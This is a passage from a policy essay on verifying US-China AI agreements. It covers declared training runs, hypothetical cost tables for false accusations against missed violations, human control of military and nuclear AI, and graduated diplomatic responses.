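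They are also so certain that China would cheat that they leave no room for an accusation to be false. A government that starts out almost sure the other side is cheating will reach that conclusion whatever its monitors report.

Panda and McKeon, who come from nuclear policy, recommend the opposite and think verification should help governments avoid planning for the worst case. The more harm a technology could do, the harder it is for a government to dismiss the worst possibility. American planners never fully stopped fearing a Soviet first strike, and Panda and McKeon see similar fears today that a rival will cross a critical AI threshold first. If monitors had to rule out every such possibility, governments would treat any remaining doubt as a reason to arm.

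This is good advice for setting a standard of proof, but the worst case is still possible. A government can give a small chance of disaster some weight without treating it as a certainty.

### A duty to declare training runs

Daley considers an agreement less restrictive than a pause. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computing on covered chips. Such a run would be illegal only if it was undeclared or unmonitored, so both sides could keep developing AI and each would get some warning of what the other was doing.

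National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters to keep records that they could not secretly alter. A jointly run technical office would compare those records with chip inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

According to Daley, states might accept such a deal only if each valued warning more than secrecy and doubted that a small lead could become a lasting monopoly. If a lead could be decisive, the state behind would still want the warning, but the state ahead would have little reason to give it.

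Even where both states want the agreement, verifying it could set off Daley's feedback loop, in which limited access leaves doubt and doubt leads to demands for more access. The computing records are sensitive because they can reveal how often a company runs experiments, where its bottlenecks are and how quickly the country could mobilize its chips. If the inspected state withholds some records, critics in the other country can use the remaining doubt to demand a higher standard of verification.

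In the earlier example, a clean result lowered the chance of cheating from 20 per cent to just under 3 per cent. If China withheld its most sensitive records and the detection rate fell from 90 to 60 per cent, a clean result would lower that chance only to about 9.5 per cent. American senators who would have accepted 3 per cent would then ask for the missing records and something extra, and China would offer less.

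Daley proposes monitoring equipment that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state check what the other side collected. He also wants both countries to test such equipment together before their negotiating positions harden. Seismologists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades. Daley expects his measures to slow the loop at most.

Because of the loop, trying to eliminate missed violations is risky. A government that insists on near-certainty of detecting them may get no agreement, and then its rival has no duty to declare anything.

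### An undeclared training run

Suppose Daley's agreement requires both countries to declare any run above 10²⁶ operations. American analysts discover that a Chinese data centre has trained a model without declaring it, and they estimate the size of the run from the number of chips and the electricity they used. For simplicity, assume the run was either legal, at exactly 10²⁶ operations, or illegal, at three times that. Ninety-five per cent of such estimates fall within a factor of 3 of the truth. Before making the estimate, the analysts thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the run was illegal.

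They are deciding whether to accuse China and leave the agreement. If the run was legal, leaving would make them 30 units worse off, because they would lose the warning that the agreement provides. If the run was illegal and the resulting lead is temporary, staying would be 10 units worse for them than leaving. If the lead is decisive, staying would be 300 units worse than leaving. These numbers are hypothetical.

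| Assumption | Net cost of a false accusation | Net cost of a missed violation | Leave if the estimate is above | False-accusation rate | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lead is temporary | 30 | 10 | 4.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.4% | 24% |
| There is a one-in-ten chance that it is decisive | 30 | 39 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.5% | 50% |
| The lead is decisive | 30 | 300 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 18% | 85% |
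| It is decisive, and a false accusation might lead to war | 300 | 300 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.8% | 44% |

When the lead is decisive rather than temporary, the threshold falls by more than half and false accusations become about 45 times as common. The Americans' initial suspicion of 10 per cent is then enough to make them leave, and they stay only if the estimate lowers it below the threshold.

The second row matters because few governments will be sure whether a lead would be decisive. Fearon and Mazarr give good reasons to doubt that it would be, but a government that is 90 per cent convinced by them should still detect twice as many violations and accept about six times as many false accusations.

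The last row weakens the argument that a decisive lead justifies acting on thin evidence. If American leaders think a lead would be decisive, Chinese leaders probably do too. They know their run was legal, so they may take the accusation as an excuse to race or as preparation for an attack. The belief that a lead would be decisive therefore increases the danger of a false accusation as well as that of a missed violation.

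Late detection has a similar effect. If China has already trained and copied the model, leaving the agreement might prevent only a tenth of the 300 units of harm. The threshold then rises back to about 3.2 × 10²⁶, even if a false accusation would do only 30 units of harm. The fear of detecting a violation too late is a good reason to monitor training while it is under way, but not to accuse on weaker evidence afterwards.

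Better estimates would reduce both errors. If 95 per cent of them fell within a factor of 1.5 of the true value, the threshold would be 2.0 × 10²⁶ for a temporary lead and 1.7 × 10²⁶ for a decisive one. In either case, the Americans would detect at least 98 per cent of illegal runs and make a false accusation less than 0.5 per cent of the time. So far, though, the experiments have mostly tested ways to tell whether chips are training, not how accurately an outsider could estimate the size of a hidden run.

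Based on the rough estimates, the agreement should tolerate false accusations less than missed violations if a lead is temporary. Daley thinks both countries might sign it under that same condition. Missed violations are the greater danger only if a lead is decisive, a response would still come in time, and an accusation would not risk a war.

### When the rule is about human control

A rule that people must make military decisions is harder to assess than a limit on computing, because a violation may show only when someone uses the weapon. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that computing leaves a footprint that monitors can measure, while a military model's future behaviour doesn't.

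Suppose inspectors watch a drill to see whether an officer really decides on each strike. A compliant unit passes 99 times in 100. A unit that normally lets software decide, but pretends otherwise during the drill, passes 95 times in 100. If the inspectors' government initially sees a 10 per cent chance that the unit is cheating, a pass lowers that only to 9.6 per cent. A failure would raise it to about 36 per cent, but 95 per cent of cheaters would pass. Changing the threshold for an accusation can't help much when the evidence is this weak.

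The harm from each error also depends on the weapon. If a state secretly lets its drones choose their own targets, its rival may only find out in battle and lose some fights as a result. But if the rival has similar drones, it could let them do the same with a software update, so the advantage might not last.

Nuclear weapons are different because a state that automates their launch also endangers itself. According to Lonergan, the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Neither has much to gain from secretly breaking that rule, so there are probably few violations to miss. A false accusation might persuade the accuser to automate its own forces so that it isn't slower than its rival. But a malfunction in an automatic launch system would be catastrophic, so even a faint suspicion is worth asking the other state about.

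A worried government could ask the other about its concerns through the incident channel that the two countries agreed on in September 2026. Lonergan classes this channel as a confidence-building measure, not as arms control.

### Which responses need strong evidence?

A government can set a different threshold for each response. The next table extends the training-run example to four responses. It assumes that each would do 30 times as much good against a cheater if the lead is decisive. The figures for the harm each would do if China had complied are again hypothetical. The table puts the harm from an attack at 3,000 because an attack could start a war between nuclear powers.

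| Response | Harm if China complied | Benefit if it cheated (temporary / decisive lead) | Chance of cheating needed (temporary / decisive lead) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask privately | 0.1 | 1 / 30 | 9% / 0.3% |
| Request an extra inspection | 1 | 5 / 150 | 17% / 0.7% |
| Leave the agreement | 30 | 10 / 300 | 75% / 9% |
| Attack the data centre | 3,000 | 10 / 300 | 99.7% / 91% |

If the Americans start with a 10 per cent suspicion, they should ask about any undeclared run they find, even before anyone has estimated its size. They need slightly more evidence to justify an extra inspection if the lead is temporary, but no further evidence if it is decisive. These low thresholds depend on questions staying private and inspectors not revealing unrelated secrets. If each inspection revealed how a Chinese company trains its models, the harm would be much greater than 1, and Daley's loop would begin.

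Daley suggests suspending each side's access to the other's markets as a further step. This would do more harm than an inspection, but a government can reverse it more easily than withdrawal from the agreement. The case for withdrawal varies most with the value of a lead, so leaders who are unsure of that value have a reason to use the milder responses first, provided these don't give a cheater time to finish.

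A government can also reduce the harm of a missed violation without accusing anyone. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that the country has less to fear from a race. Mazarr proposes similar measures for society as a whole, including better protection for power grids and other infrastructure. If such measures cut the harm of a missed violation from 300 to 60, the threshold for leaving the agreement would rise from 1.7 to 2.7 × 10²⁶, and the false-accusation rate would fall from 18 to 4 per cent.

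Some kinds of resilience would interfere with verification, though. Mazarr's list includes hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry, and a state that hid its data centres to protect them from attack would look like one that was cheating. Spare capacity and stronger cyber defences raise less suspicion.

An attack needs very strong evidence even if the lead is decisive. In the example, only about 9 per cent of illegal runs would produce an estimate high enough to justify an attack, so a government would nearly always need another kind of evidence as well. The table's finding that the government would need to be 91 per cent sure assumes that the attack would stop the project. If the attack had only an even chance of stopping it, the government would have to be about 95 per cent sure.
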